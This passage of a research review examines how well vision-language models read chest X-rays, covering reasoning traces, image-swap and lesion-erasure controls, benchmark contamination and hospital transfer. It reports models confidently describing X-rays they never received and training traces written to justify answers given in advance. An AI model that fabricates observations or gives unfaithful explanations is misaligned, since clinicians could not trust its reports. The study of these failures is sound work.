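Better reasoning traces don't necessarily mean better answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct before training it to become X-Ragent, asking the same questions with one prompt that required only an answer and four that also required a trace.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Best prompt with a trace | Worst prompt with a trace |
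|---|---|---|---|
| ChestAgentBench | 55.1% | 51.1% | 47.3% |
| CheXbench (618 questions) | 65.5% | 60.1% | 56.7% |
| SLAKE | 72.8% | 62.3% | 45.6% |

Requiring a trace lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on ChestAgentBench, 10.5 on SLAKE and 5.4 on the third benchmark, even with the best of the four prompts for each. The SLAKE test has only 114 questions, so its drop is 12 answers. ChestAgentBench has 2,500 questions, and its loss of 100 correct answers is too large to attribute to chance.

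The loss may occur because an early mistake influences everything the model writes afterwards. For example, a model that wrongly describes the costophrenic angles as sharp is likely to conclude that there is no effusion, although it might have reported one if asked directly. Some of the loss may also come from answers in the wrong format. On SLAKE, results ranged from 45.6% to 62.3% depending on the wording of the prompt.

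In April 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. Their small model, CheXOne, can answer with or without a reasoning trace. On ReXVQA, it scored 96.2% with a trace and 94.7% without, which means it made 28% fewer errors with a trace.

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
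|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| Training before the comparison | No added chest X-ray training | 14.7 million examples, 4.5 million with traces, then reinforcement learning |
| Questions | Three benchmarks | ReXVQA, whose training questions were in the training data |
| Effect of a trace | −4.0 to −10.5 points | +1.5 points |

Training is the most likely explanation. Qwen3-VL produced chest X-ray reasoning because a prompt asked for it, whereas CheXOne was trained on millions of examples. CheXOne's reinforcement learning also used only prompts that asked for a trace, and rewarded the correct answers that followed. Its direct answers were not trained this way, which gives the version with a trace an advantage in the comparison.

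CheXOne kept most of its gain from reinforcement learning when it answered without writing out its reasoning. It scored 89.2% on ReXVQA before that stage and 94.7% afterwards when answering directly. Writing out the reasoning added only another 1.5 points. Training the model to reason may have improved how it reads films or handles the questions, even when it doesn't write out the steps. Reinforcement learning on direct answers might have achieved the same gain, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that experiment.

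It is also unclear how precise the 1.5-point figure is. ReXVQA's public test set has 40,858 questions, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But the published confidence interval for the 96.2% score, 95.2% to 97.4%, is about six times as wide as that many questions should produce. An interval that wide would fit a sample of roughly 1,100 questions, in which 1.5 points would be only about 17 questions.

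The type of question probably matters too. CheXOne scored far higher on ReXVQA than the three radiology residents, so it has evidently learned much about how the benchmark's questions and answers work. A reasoning trace may help a model use that knowledge without helping it detect an abnormality. That would fit the VQA-RAD results, where general training in reasoning didn't help Qwen3-VL.

Wang and colleagues also found that training can reverse the poor results of prompting. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, their model scored 67.4% on ChestAgentBench with a trace and without tools, 12.3 points above the original model's direct answers. Tools that magnify regions, look up diseases and supply measurements raised the score to 71.7%. Replacing the report-style reasoning in the training data with more of the other examples lowered the score to 66.2%. But the report-style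 examples also contained findings from real reports, so removing them took away medical information as well as reasoning.

Neither study compares a model trained with traces to one trained without them, using the same films, questions and amount of training. Testing two such models on unfamiliar questions would show whether the reasoning itself helps. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that demanding a trace from a model without suitable training can make its answers worse, and that a model trained to reason can do slightly better with a trace on familiar kinds of question.

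### Faithful traces and factual ones

Even when a trace improves accuracy, it may not explain the answer. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *factual* if its statements about the X-ray are true. A trace can have either quality without the other.

Suppose a model has learned that the answer to questions about cardiomegaly is usually yes. It answers yes for the invented patient, and its trace gives her heart's width as 58% of her chest's. The trace is factual because that measurement is correct, but it is unfaithful because the model would have answered yes for a normal heart as well.

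Suppose another model misplaces one edge of her heart. It measures the heart as 940 pixels wide, computes a ratio of 0.47 and answers no because the ratio is below 0.50. The trace is faithful because the ratio determined the answer, but it isn't factual. A radiologist could find the misplaced edge and correct the diagnosis. The unfaithful trace contains no error for the radiologist to correct, and the same behavior will produce a wrong answer for the next patient with a normal heart.

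Most reasoning scores, including RadRScore, don't measure faithfulness. In CXReasonBench, the model selects its criterion after giving a diagnosis, so a correct choice shows that it can identify the right criterion, but not that it used the criterion to reach the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had five radiologists rate whether CheXOne's traces "logically and causally" supported its answers, and the average rating was 4.3 on a scale from −10 to 10. The radiologists could judge whether a trace was a good argument for the answer, but they couldn't see what had caused the model to give that answer.

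The way researchers produce training traces is another reason for doubt. For CheXOne, a language model was given the report, the question and the correct answer, but not the X-ray. It was told to write as if it had seen the findings on the X-ray and never to hint at the report. Each trace therefore justifies an answer supplied in advance. Another model trained on millions of these traces may become good at justifying answers, regardless of how it reaches them.

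Human traces avoid that problem, but a model that imitates them may still work differently from a radiologist. Sharma and colleagues compared the regions readers had marked with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image influenced a model's output. The average correlation was 0.083 for the model trained on human traces alone and −0.004 for the one also trained on the marked regions. Grad-CAM is only an approximation, but there is no sign that learning to write a radiologist's coordinates made the model use the same parts of the X-ray.

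A more direct test is to change the information the model is given and see whether its answer changes. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which X-Ragent answered correctly until they gave it a misleading measurement of the difference in size between the lungs, and it then chose another option. Such dependence on the measurements was uncommon. Supplying them changed whether the answer was right only 12 times across 613 films with an unsuitable view.

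Researchers can test a trace in the same way. They could change "58%" to "44%" in the first model's trace about the invented patient and let the model continue to an answer. If it still answered yes, the number had no effect. If it switched to no, the answer depended on the number, but the original 58% might still have been a lucky guess. Researchers would have to change the film to find out whether the number came from it.

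## Does the answer depend on the image?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a film is to change the film, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have removed the film, swapped it for another patient's and altered only the part that shows the finding. They found that a model can score well on some benchmarks without any film, and that models that do use the film often use it less than their accuracy suggests.

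### How a model can be right without the film

Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the question alone. "Where is the pleural effusion?" implies that there is one, and an effusion usually collects at the bottom of the chest. Implausible wrong options also make guessing easier. If three of the four options are rare diseases and the fourth is an effusion, the effusion is a good guess.

A program can also guess answers from how often each disease appears. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions about effusions and fractures, and the reference answer is "yes" for 70% of the effusion questions and "no" for 70% of the fracture questions. A program that always answers yes about effusions and no about fractures has an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 70% without using the image. Balanced accuracy guards against a program that gives the same answer to every question, but not against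 one that has a different fixed answer for each finding. Researchers can detect the second kind by calculating balanced accuracy separately for each finding, which gives 50%.

Language models that write questions may, for example, make the correct option longer or more precise than the others. Another model can learn such patterns from the training questions even if no person has noticed them.

Models may also have seen the test material before. The X-rays and reports behind RadRBench-CXR come from public datasets, and Google trained its MedGemma models on one such dataset, MIMIC-CXR. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, answered two sets of questions more accurately when the prompt named the benchmark. This is consistent with the model having learned something about those benchmarks in training.

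### Descriptions of films that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, including chest X-rays, and gave them to models without the images. They call a confident description of a missing image a *mirage*. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray it had not received, GPT-5 wrote a normal report with findings and impression sections. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%.

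Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70–80% of their accuracy with them. They call this ratio the mirage score. They report that in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy the images provided.

Neither result accounts for guessing, so both are less damning than they seem. One of the benchmarks was a set of 430 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% on such questions with the images and 50% without them, by guessing at random, would have a mirage score of 67%. Its score without the images would also be twice the 25 points that the images added.

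Rescaling for chance gives a fairer figure. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%. Rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, the results were 57% with images and 30% without. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of visual skill. The prompts for these benchmarks told the models to choose an answer, so the scores don't show whether the models would have asked for the missing image if they could.

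The same difficulty affects attempts to measure mirages with multiple-choice questions. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a language model judged whether the tested models' replies expressed any doubt. But the basic prompt told those models to reply with only the letter of an option, which left them no way to express it.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models and found that models that perform similarly with images can perform very differently without them. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% with the images to 67.6% without them.

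The wording of a text-only test can also affect scores. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. However, the prompt that asked for a guess also asked for a written reason, which could also have affected the scores. Either way, benchmark makers who ask a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

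Removing the image lowers scores for reasoning traces more than it lowers answer accuracy. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced each medical image with a blank one and used a language model to grade the traces against checklists. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.9%, a relative drop of 24%, while its trace score fell from 70.5 to 41.0, a relative drop of 42%. Guessing explains part of the difference, because it keeps accuracy well above zero but adds little to a checklist score. The perception part of the trace score fell by 48% and the medical knowledge part by 25%, so a benchmark that graded the two separately would detect a missing image more easily.

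### A text-only model at the top of ReXVQA

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, to exploit the questions in the ReXVQA benchmark. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers without the X-rays. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the questions earlier.

On ReXVQA's private test questions, the text-only model outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. These radiologists were presumably the three residents Pal and colleagues tested, who averaged 70.9%. The model also wrote explanations similar to the reference ones, describing X-rays it had never received.

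This is strong evidence that many of ReXVQA's questions can be answered from their text alone, but much weaker evidence about how other models answer them. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style. A model without that training might not know the patterns and might rely on the X-ray. The residents hadn't studied such questions either, so the comparison with them measures familiarity with ReXVQA rather than skill in radiology.

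The result matters most for models that did train on ReXVQA. CheXOne, whose training data included the benchmark's training questions, scored 96.2% with a reasoning trace. Some of that accuracy could come from the wording of the questions. Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without a trace, but that comparison can't show how much. Running CheXOne on the same questions without the films would give a first estimate.

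### Removing the questions that models can guess

*B-Clean*, Asadi and colleagues' remedy, filters an existing benchmark in three steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

Another option is to train a text-only model on the benchmark's questions and remove those it gets right, but the researchers left this step out of their test. Using three models, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM shrank from 2,000 questions to 514, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on it with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

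B-Clean removes good questions along with bad ones. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so the method would remove about half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because every model fails them without the image. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that weren't used in the filtering.

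The method doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, the simplest format in RadRBench-CXR. If every model gives an answer without the image, the only questions left are those that all of them got wrong. A program could then score 100% without the images by reversing any one model's answers.

### Swapping one patient's film for another's

An image swap replaces the patient's film with another patient's. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran such a test on eight open-weight systems. Five were VLMs, and two were text-only controls that received the question but no film. The last, RAD-DINO, was an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, which used the film but no written question.

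The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In the 452 from MS-CXR, the finding was always present and a radiologist had marked its location with a box. Another 1,400 used labels from MIMIC-CXR reports. These covered 50 films with and 50 without each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal films. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a planted error, described the film.

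The researchers made two swaps for each question about a finding. Suppose a model correctly answers that the film of the invented 72-year-old patient shows an effusion. In a *same-label swap*, it receives another patient's film that also shows an effusion, so it should still answer yes. In an *opposite-label swap*, it receives a film without one and should change its answer to no. Three measures summarise the results for all the questions the model first answered correctly:

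answer-kept rate = answers unchanged after the same-label swap / all correct answers

flip rate = answers changed after the opposite-label swap / all correct answers

swap premium = flip rate − (1 − answer-kept rate)

The swap premium, which Lotfinia and colleagues call the swap specificity premium, is the percentage of initially correct answers that change after an opposite-label swap minus the percentage that change after a same-label swap, where only the patient is different. MedGemma-1.5-4B first answered 1,249 of these questions correctly. The published rates imply that it changed 298 of those answers (23.9%) after the same-label swap. It changed 668 (53.5%) after the opposite-label swap, so its premium is 53.5 − 23.9, or 29.6 percentage points. A model that ignores the film changes no answers after either swap, so its premium is 0 however accurate it is.

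| System | Accuracy, all questions | Answer-kept rate | Flip rate | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (film only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
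| MedGemma-27B (question only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the questions about findings. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered yes to every question it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so there is no sign that its answers depended on the finding. The other four systems with access to the film used it, but kept about half of their correct answers when the film no longer supported them.

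That last result could mean the systems often ignored the film or that they misread it. The swap premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films, so MedGemma-1.5-4B's 29.6 points correspond to a balanced accuracy of 65%. A model that relied only on the film and was right 65% of the time, whatever the finding, would keep 65% of its answers after the same-label swap and change 65% after the other swap. MedGemma-1.5-4B kept more and changed fewer, which suggests it tended to give a fixed answer for some findings.

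The results for individual findings support this explanation. After the opposite-label swap, the four systems changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed only 2–6% of those about atelectasis. But RAD-DINO, which has no language model, also kept more answers than it changed. A classifier that nearly always reports a finding would show the same pattern, so a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the wording of the question was the cause.

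A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model reads films well either, because the replacement film may differ in its view, tubes or other findings, and the model could be responding to those. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the questions for which all three films had the same view, the four systems' premiums were still 16 to 34 points. Every system also stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital.

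### What the text-only control scored

MedGemma-27B can process images, but as a control it received only the questions. It scored 55.3% on those it answered, higher than two of the VLMs that received the X-rays. Counting the 251 questions it declined as wrong reduces its score to 49.8%, still higher than both.

On the 452 MS-CXR questions, the control scored 91.8%, and it beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 percentage points on the questions both answered. The finding was present on every one of these films, and the control answered yes to 93% of all questions about findings, so its high score isn't a sign of medical insight. Always answering yes would have scored 100%. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where the correct answer was slightly more often "no", the control scored 46.4%.

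On the 1,976 questions that required the film, Gemma-4-26B beat the control by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, Qwen3-VL-32B by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These margins are small, but they measure what the films contributed better than the models' overall accuracy does.

The researchers also replaced every film with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a question about a finding in these images, they answered no, so their accuracy depended on how many of the reference answers were "no". Any test that removes the film measures a model's default answer as well as its reliance on the image. Image swaps avoid this problem because the model always receives a real chest X-ray.

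### Covering the marked region

For the MS-CXR questions, Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

| System | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
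|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Most correct answers stayed the same when the researchers covered the box marking a finding, but those answers may still have depended on the evidence in the image. RAD-DINO used only the X-ray, yet it changed the fewest answers of all. Signs of disease often extend beyond the box, and when a finding had several boxes, the researchers covered only one. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes, and one rated 58 as accurate and the other 47.

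Radiologists also kept most of their correct answers when the marked region was covered. Two of them read 100 of the films with and without the covering. One changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other 13.3%, while the three VLMs in the table changed 20.5–27.7% on the same films. By this measure, the models relied on the marked regions about as much as the radiologists did. Swaps are the better test of whether a model uses the film at all, and covering a region is more useful for comparing regions.

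High confidence in an answer did not mean that the answer depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B assigned an average probability of 82% to correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 94% to those that didn't. The other systems that used the film showed the same tendency. An answer that the model only slightly prefers is easier to change, which helps explain the difference. Still, a doctor couldn't use high confidence as a sign that the model had found the abnormality.

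### Radiologists on the same questions

Two board-certified radiologists answered the same kind of question on 200 films, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The main difference was in false alarms. The four systems that used the film were about as sensitive as the radiologists, but they reported the finding on 40–49% of the films without it.

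The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the radiologists viewed the films at 512 × 512 pixels and the systems received them at 224 × 224, a resolution that could hide a thin pneumothorax line. The systems also had to answer in a single word, except for one text-only control that could reason first. For the films without a finding, software derived the reference answers from the reports. The two radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the films.

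Comparing models with human readers can be misleading. On the study's other set, which had 80 films, Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B each beat one of three human readers. But every film had the finding in question, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes. The text-only control scored 83.8%, higher than any of the three readers.

### Erasing the finding from the image

The eight systems that Lotfinia and colleagues audited all had open weights, so the audit did not directly test the strongest commercial models. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these in October and November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The images included chest X-rays, colonoscopy frames, ultrasound images and scans.

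The researchers used software to fill in a lesion so that it looked like the surrounding tissue, instead of swapping one patient's image for another's. In a control version, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. A model that uses the lesion should report it in the control version but not in the version without it.

The nine models were right about 83–89% of the images that contained a lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41–62% of the images from which the software had erased the lesion. On a blank grey image, none reported a finding and all asked for a better image, so a blank-image test alone would have suggested that the models relied on what the image showed. The blank-image result contrasts with the high rates of mirages in Asadi and colleagues' study, but the nine models were newer, received a blank image instead of none, and were allowed to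 ask for another.

Some of the erased lesions may still have been detectable. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 of the edited images and reported the finding on 16. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32–56%). Poor editing therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, although 20 images of several kinds can't give a precise rate for chest films.

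The results for chest X-rays alone are worse, but the sample is small. When three of the models were tested on 36 chest films with a lesion, erasing the lesion produced at most three more denials of the finding than the control edit did. Signs of the lesion may have remained outside the erased area, and the method doesn't suit diffuse findings such as edema. It also can't reliably remove a pneumothorax, because the line at the edge of the lung and the absence of vessels beyond it may still be visible.

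Gurram and colleagues tested pneumothorax detection on 600 unedited films, half of which showed a pneumothorax. The results correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 73% for Gemini 4 Argon, 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chance would give 50%, so all three models extracted some information from the films, but they were far from reliable.

Training can improve a model's results on the erasure test without making it better at reading X-rays. The researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions while still answering correctly on 85% of the images with a lesion. But it missed every pneumothorax in a test of 100 unedited films that each showed one. Its training data included very few examples of pneumothorax. A benchmark that used erased images would therefore also need ordinary films of each finding.

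*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to generate versions of a patient's film that differ in a chosen, localised feature. This may make more realistic edits possible. The edits would be as precise as erasing a lesion and look as natural as a swapped film, provided that radiologists confirmed the finding had gone.

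### Controls that a benchmark could publish

Fan and colleagues report no text-only control in the main text of their paper on RadRBench-CXR. ChestX-Reasoner was trained on questions built the same way as the test questions, so some of its 80.0% score on yes-or-no diagnosis could come from patterns in the questions. Each type of task needs a slightly different control.

| Task | Change to the input | What the result would show |
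|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | Same-label and opposite-label swaps | Whether answers follow the finding |
| Multiple choice | No film, with a text-only model trained on the benchmark's training questions | How much the wording and options give away |
| Anomaly detection | Another patient's film | The RaTEScore that a typical list earns |
| Temporal comparison | The same film twice | Whether the model reports a change where there is none |
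| Reasoning trace | Another patient's film | The RadRScore that plausible but unrelated observations earn |

A text-only control is more informative when researchers publish the results for each question, not just the average. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, sorts answers into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. If a model scores 60% with images and 50% without, adding the images may have changed 10% of its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or 35% from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. The averages are the same in both cases, but in the second the images often mislead the model.

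Results for normal and abnormal images should also be reported separately, because an average over both can hide a model's tendency to choose the same answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, reports that accuracy on its multiple-choice questions falls close to chance without the images. In this text-only test, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was very accurate on normal cases and very inaccurate on abnormal ones.

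These controls take little work compared with building a benchmark. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their swaps and covered regions require a few thousand extra answers from each system. The swaps require only a label for each film, so researchers can also run them on commercial models whose weights are private.

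## What the scores say about clinical reliability

A model that answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and changes its answers when researchers swap the image, can evidently read chest X-rays to some extent. A hospital that wanted to use the model would still have to assume that it works on the hospital's own images, that it works on the patients who come in, that correct answers add up to a correct report, and that radiologists do better with it than without it. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

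### From one hospital's films to another's

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, in how many patients they X-ray in bed, and in how their radiologists word reports. A model can learn these local features, so a fair test of whether it works at other hospitals needs X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data.

Fan and colleagues' chart of ChestX-Reasoner's training data includes RSNA and SIIM, the same two datasets they use for "cross-center validation." Because of this overlap, the test can't show how the model would do at an unfamiliar hospital. It may still show whether reasoning learned from other hospitals' reports helps on the RSNA and SIIM films, which have no reports and so supplied answers without reasoning during training. The accuracies in the main text also combine all the sources, so they would hide any drop on these films.

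CX-Mind's scores for locating disease raise a similar doubt. Li and colleagues describe the RSNA and CXR-AL14 datasets as unfamiliar to the model in this test, but list both among the 23 they collected to train it. They may have held back some of the X-rays, but the model would still have trained on others from the same sources.

Their test at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai is more convincing. The 4,031 films, called Rui-CXR, came from the hospital's orthopaedics department rather than a public dataset. CX-Mind had to name the most likely findings without being given options. Its first answer was right for 53% of the films with lung opacity, compared with 97% on MIMIC-CXR questions about combinations of diseases. CX-Mind's other results suggest that the format of the questions, rather than the new hospital, explains the gap. The "original model" in this table is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which the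 researchers built CX-Mind.

| Task and source | Original model | CX-Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Four combinations, MIMIC-CXR | 21.0% | 97.0% |
| Four combinations, CheXpert | 25.5% | 95.5% |
| List without options, MIMIC-CXR | 35.5% | 41.5% |
| List without options, CheXpert | 10.0% | 13.0% |

Li and colleagues scored each list by dividing the number of findings it shared with the reference by the number that appeared in either. They counted a list as correct if this overlap was above one half. If a model listed cardiomegaly and effusion for the invented 72-year-old patient, who also has edema, the overlap would be two-thirds and the list would pass. Naming one of two findings gives exactly one half, which fails. This strict threshold makes the scores look worse than the lists were, since CX-Mind's average overlap was 52% on MIMIC-CXR and 47% on CheXpert. Still, removing the answer options lowered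 CX-Mind's score far more than any plausible change of hospital would, and the drop occurred on films from familiar sources.

The 53% doesn't show whether performance fell sharply or held up at Ruijin, because the researchers never asked the same kind of question in both places. They report that CX-Mind beat the other models on lung opacity by an average of 20 percentage points, so at least some of its advantage carried over. It did worse on rarer categories such as lung lesions. These scores also don't account for false alarms, so a program that always answered "lung opacity" would score 100% on that finding.

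Internists and surgeons then rated four models' answers on 390 of the X-rays. CX-Mind had the highest average on all five criteria, including clinical relevance and use of evidence, while ChestX-Reasoner averaged about 3.5 out of 5. The doctors saw the reference answer beside each response, and none of the responses came from a human. The ratings can therefore be used to compare the models, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough to use.

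### From test sets to ordinary patients

Rui-CXR films come from a real hospital but aren't typical of it. Li and colleagues started with 80,648 patients and removed 12,292 images that had severe artefacts or weren't standard PA views. A keyword search for the target findings reduced the rest to 8,059, and they dropped half of those because the reports were too brief or didn't match the labels, leaving only 5% of the original set. This process removed bedside and poor-quality films, which a hospital can't avoid, and favoured patients with something to find. A model's positive answer is less likely to be correct when the disease is rarer among the patients it is used on.

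Results from two simulated examinations suggest how much the mix of normal and abnormal films can matter. The examinations for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), a UK qualification for radiologists, aren't public, so Harrison.ai built its own versions of two of them to test its model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. In Rapid Reporting, which the college retired in 2025, each sheet had 30 films from various parts of the body, about half of them normal, and a candidate had to get 27 right to pass. In Short Cases, which replaced it, all 25 films are abnormal and the candidate describes each one. In Harrison.ai's version, a language model marked each description from 0 to 5.

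The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives these results. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is the same model in a larger system that can use the company's other models.

| System | Rapid Reporting: sheets passed, out of 70 | Short Cases: sheets passed, out of 16 | Short Cases: median mark, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 11 | 10 | 86.5 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 17 | 8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 44.0 |
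| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

The larger system did better when every film was abnormal and worse when half were normal. Harrison.ai attributes the decline to its more detailed answers, which lose marks on normal films. The differences in sheets passed are small enough to be due to chance, but accuracy also fell from 82.8% to 78.3% on 1,053 closed questions about whether a film was normal. A benchmark with only abnormal films would have shown an improvement. In a hospital where most films are normal, the larger system could raise more false alarms.

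The pass rates also exaggerate the differences between models. If each film is an independent trial, a model that reads 83% of films correctly passes about 23% of Rapid Reporting sheets, while one that reads 70% correctly passes about 1%. A model that passes none of 70 sheets may therefore still read about 70% of films correctly.

The general models were also tested at a disadvantage. Harrison.ai ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, while its own model could use 300. A third of a radiologist's usual description might not fit in Claude's limit. However, the Short Cases pass mark may have been too strict, since the company's own radiologists would have set it lower.

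Despite these reservations, passing any sheets is an achievement for a model, and the gap between Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the others is so large that the settings alone probably don't explain it. But the best system still failed six of the 16 Short Cases sheets. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24% of the Rapid Reporting sheets, whereas the company reports that 40–59% of human candidates passed the real examination at their first attempt.

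### A board examination with and without images

The strongest examination result for a general model comes from Japan. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 327 questions with images. Candidates need at least five years of radiology training to sit this examination. The questions aren't publicly available online, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The official answers are also secret, so experienced radiologists set the reference answers by consensus.

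Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3%. On the 94 questions from 2025, it scored 88%, compared with 65–83% for five radiologists who had just passed the examination. The radiologists' scores are approximate because they reproduced their answers three months later from memory or notes, and answered again any questions whose answers they had forgotten.

The researchers also tested three of the models without images and with images from a different question. The last three columns give the number of correct answers out of 94.

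| Model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | 2025, no images | 2025, correct images | 2025, wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% | 72 | 83 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% | 76 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 73 | 75 | 69 |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the images. Adding them raised its score by 11 percentage points overall, and it scored lower with the wrong images than with none. Two radiologists who didn't know which model wrote each response also rated its descriptions of the images highest.

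Gemini 3 Pro answered 77% of the 2025 questions correctly without seeing any images, more than the radiologists' average of 72%. The text of a question can include a patient's age, symptoms and history, so a high score is good evidence of medical knowledge but weaker evidence that a model can read images.

The questions also leave out part of a radiologist's work. One describes a pregnant woman in her thirties with a suspected ovarian tumour and provides three selected MRI images and five possible diagnoses. The candidate has to interpret the mass but doesn't have to notice it among hundreds of images, or decide whether a scan is normal. Kim and Mansfield found that most missed diagnoses in practice are failures to notice something.

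The examination covers every kind of imaging, so it offers little direct evidence about chest films. Gurram and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon, from the generation after Gemini 3 Pro, was still unreliable at detecting pneumothorax. This is compatible with the examination result, because finding a thin line on a film takes different skills from choosing among diagnoses for a described patient.

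### Five models in an emergency department

A hospital needs a report that covers the whole film. A model could answer every benchmark question about the invented 72-year-old patient correctly and still report a nodule that isn't there, because none of the questions was about nodules. Small error rates also add up. A model that gets each of ten independent judgements right 95% of the time writes an error-free report only about 60% of the time.

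*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whole reports for 478 adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. Each had a frontal chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, and about half of the X-rays were AP films.

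Five medical VLMs wrote a report on each X-ray without the patient's history or earlier X-rays. One of them, AIRead, is a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai. The other four, Google's MedGemma, Microsoft's MAIRA-2, Harvard's MedVersa and Alibaba's Lingshu, are openly available.

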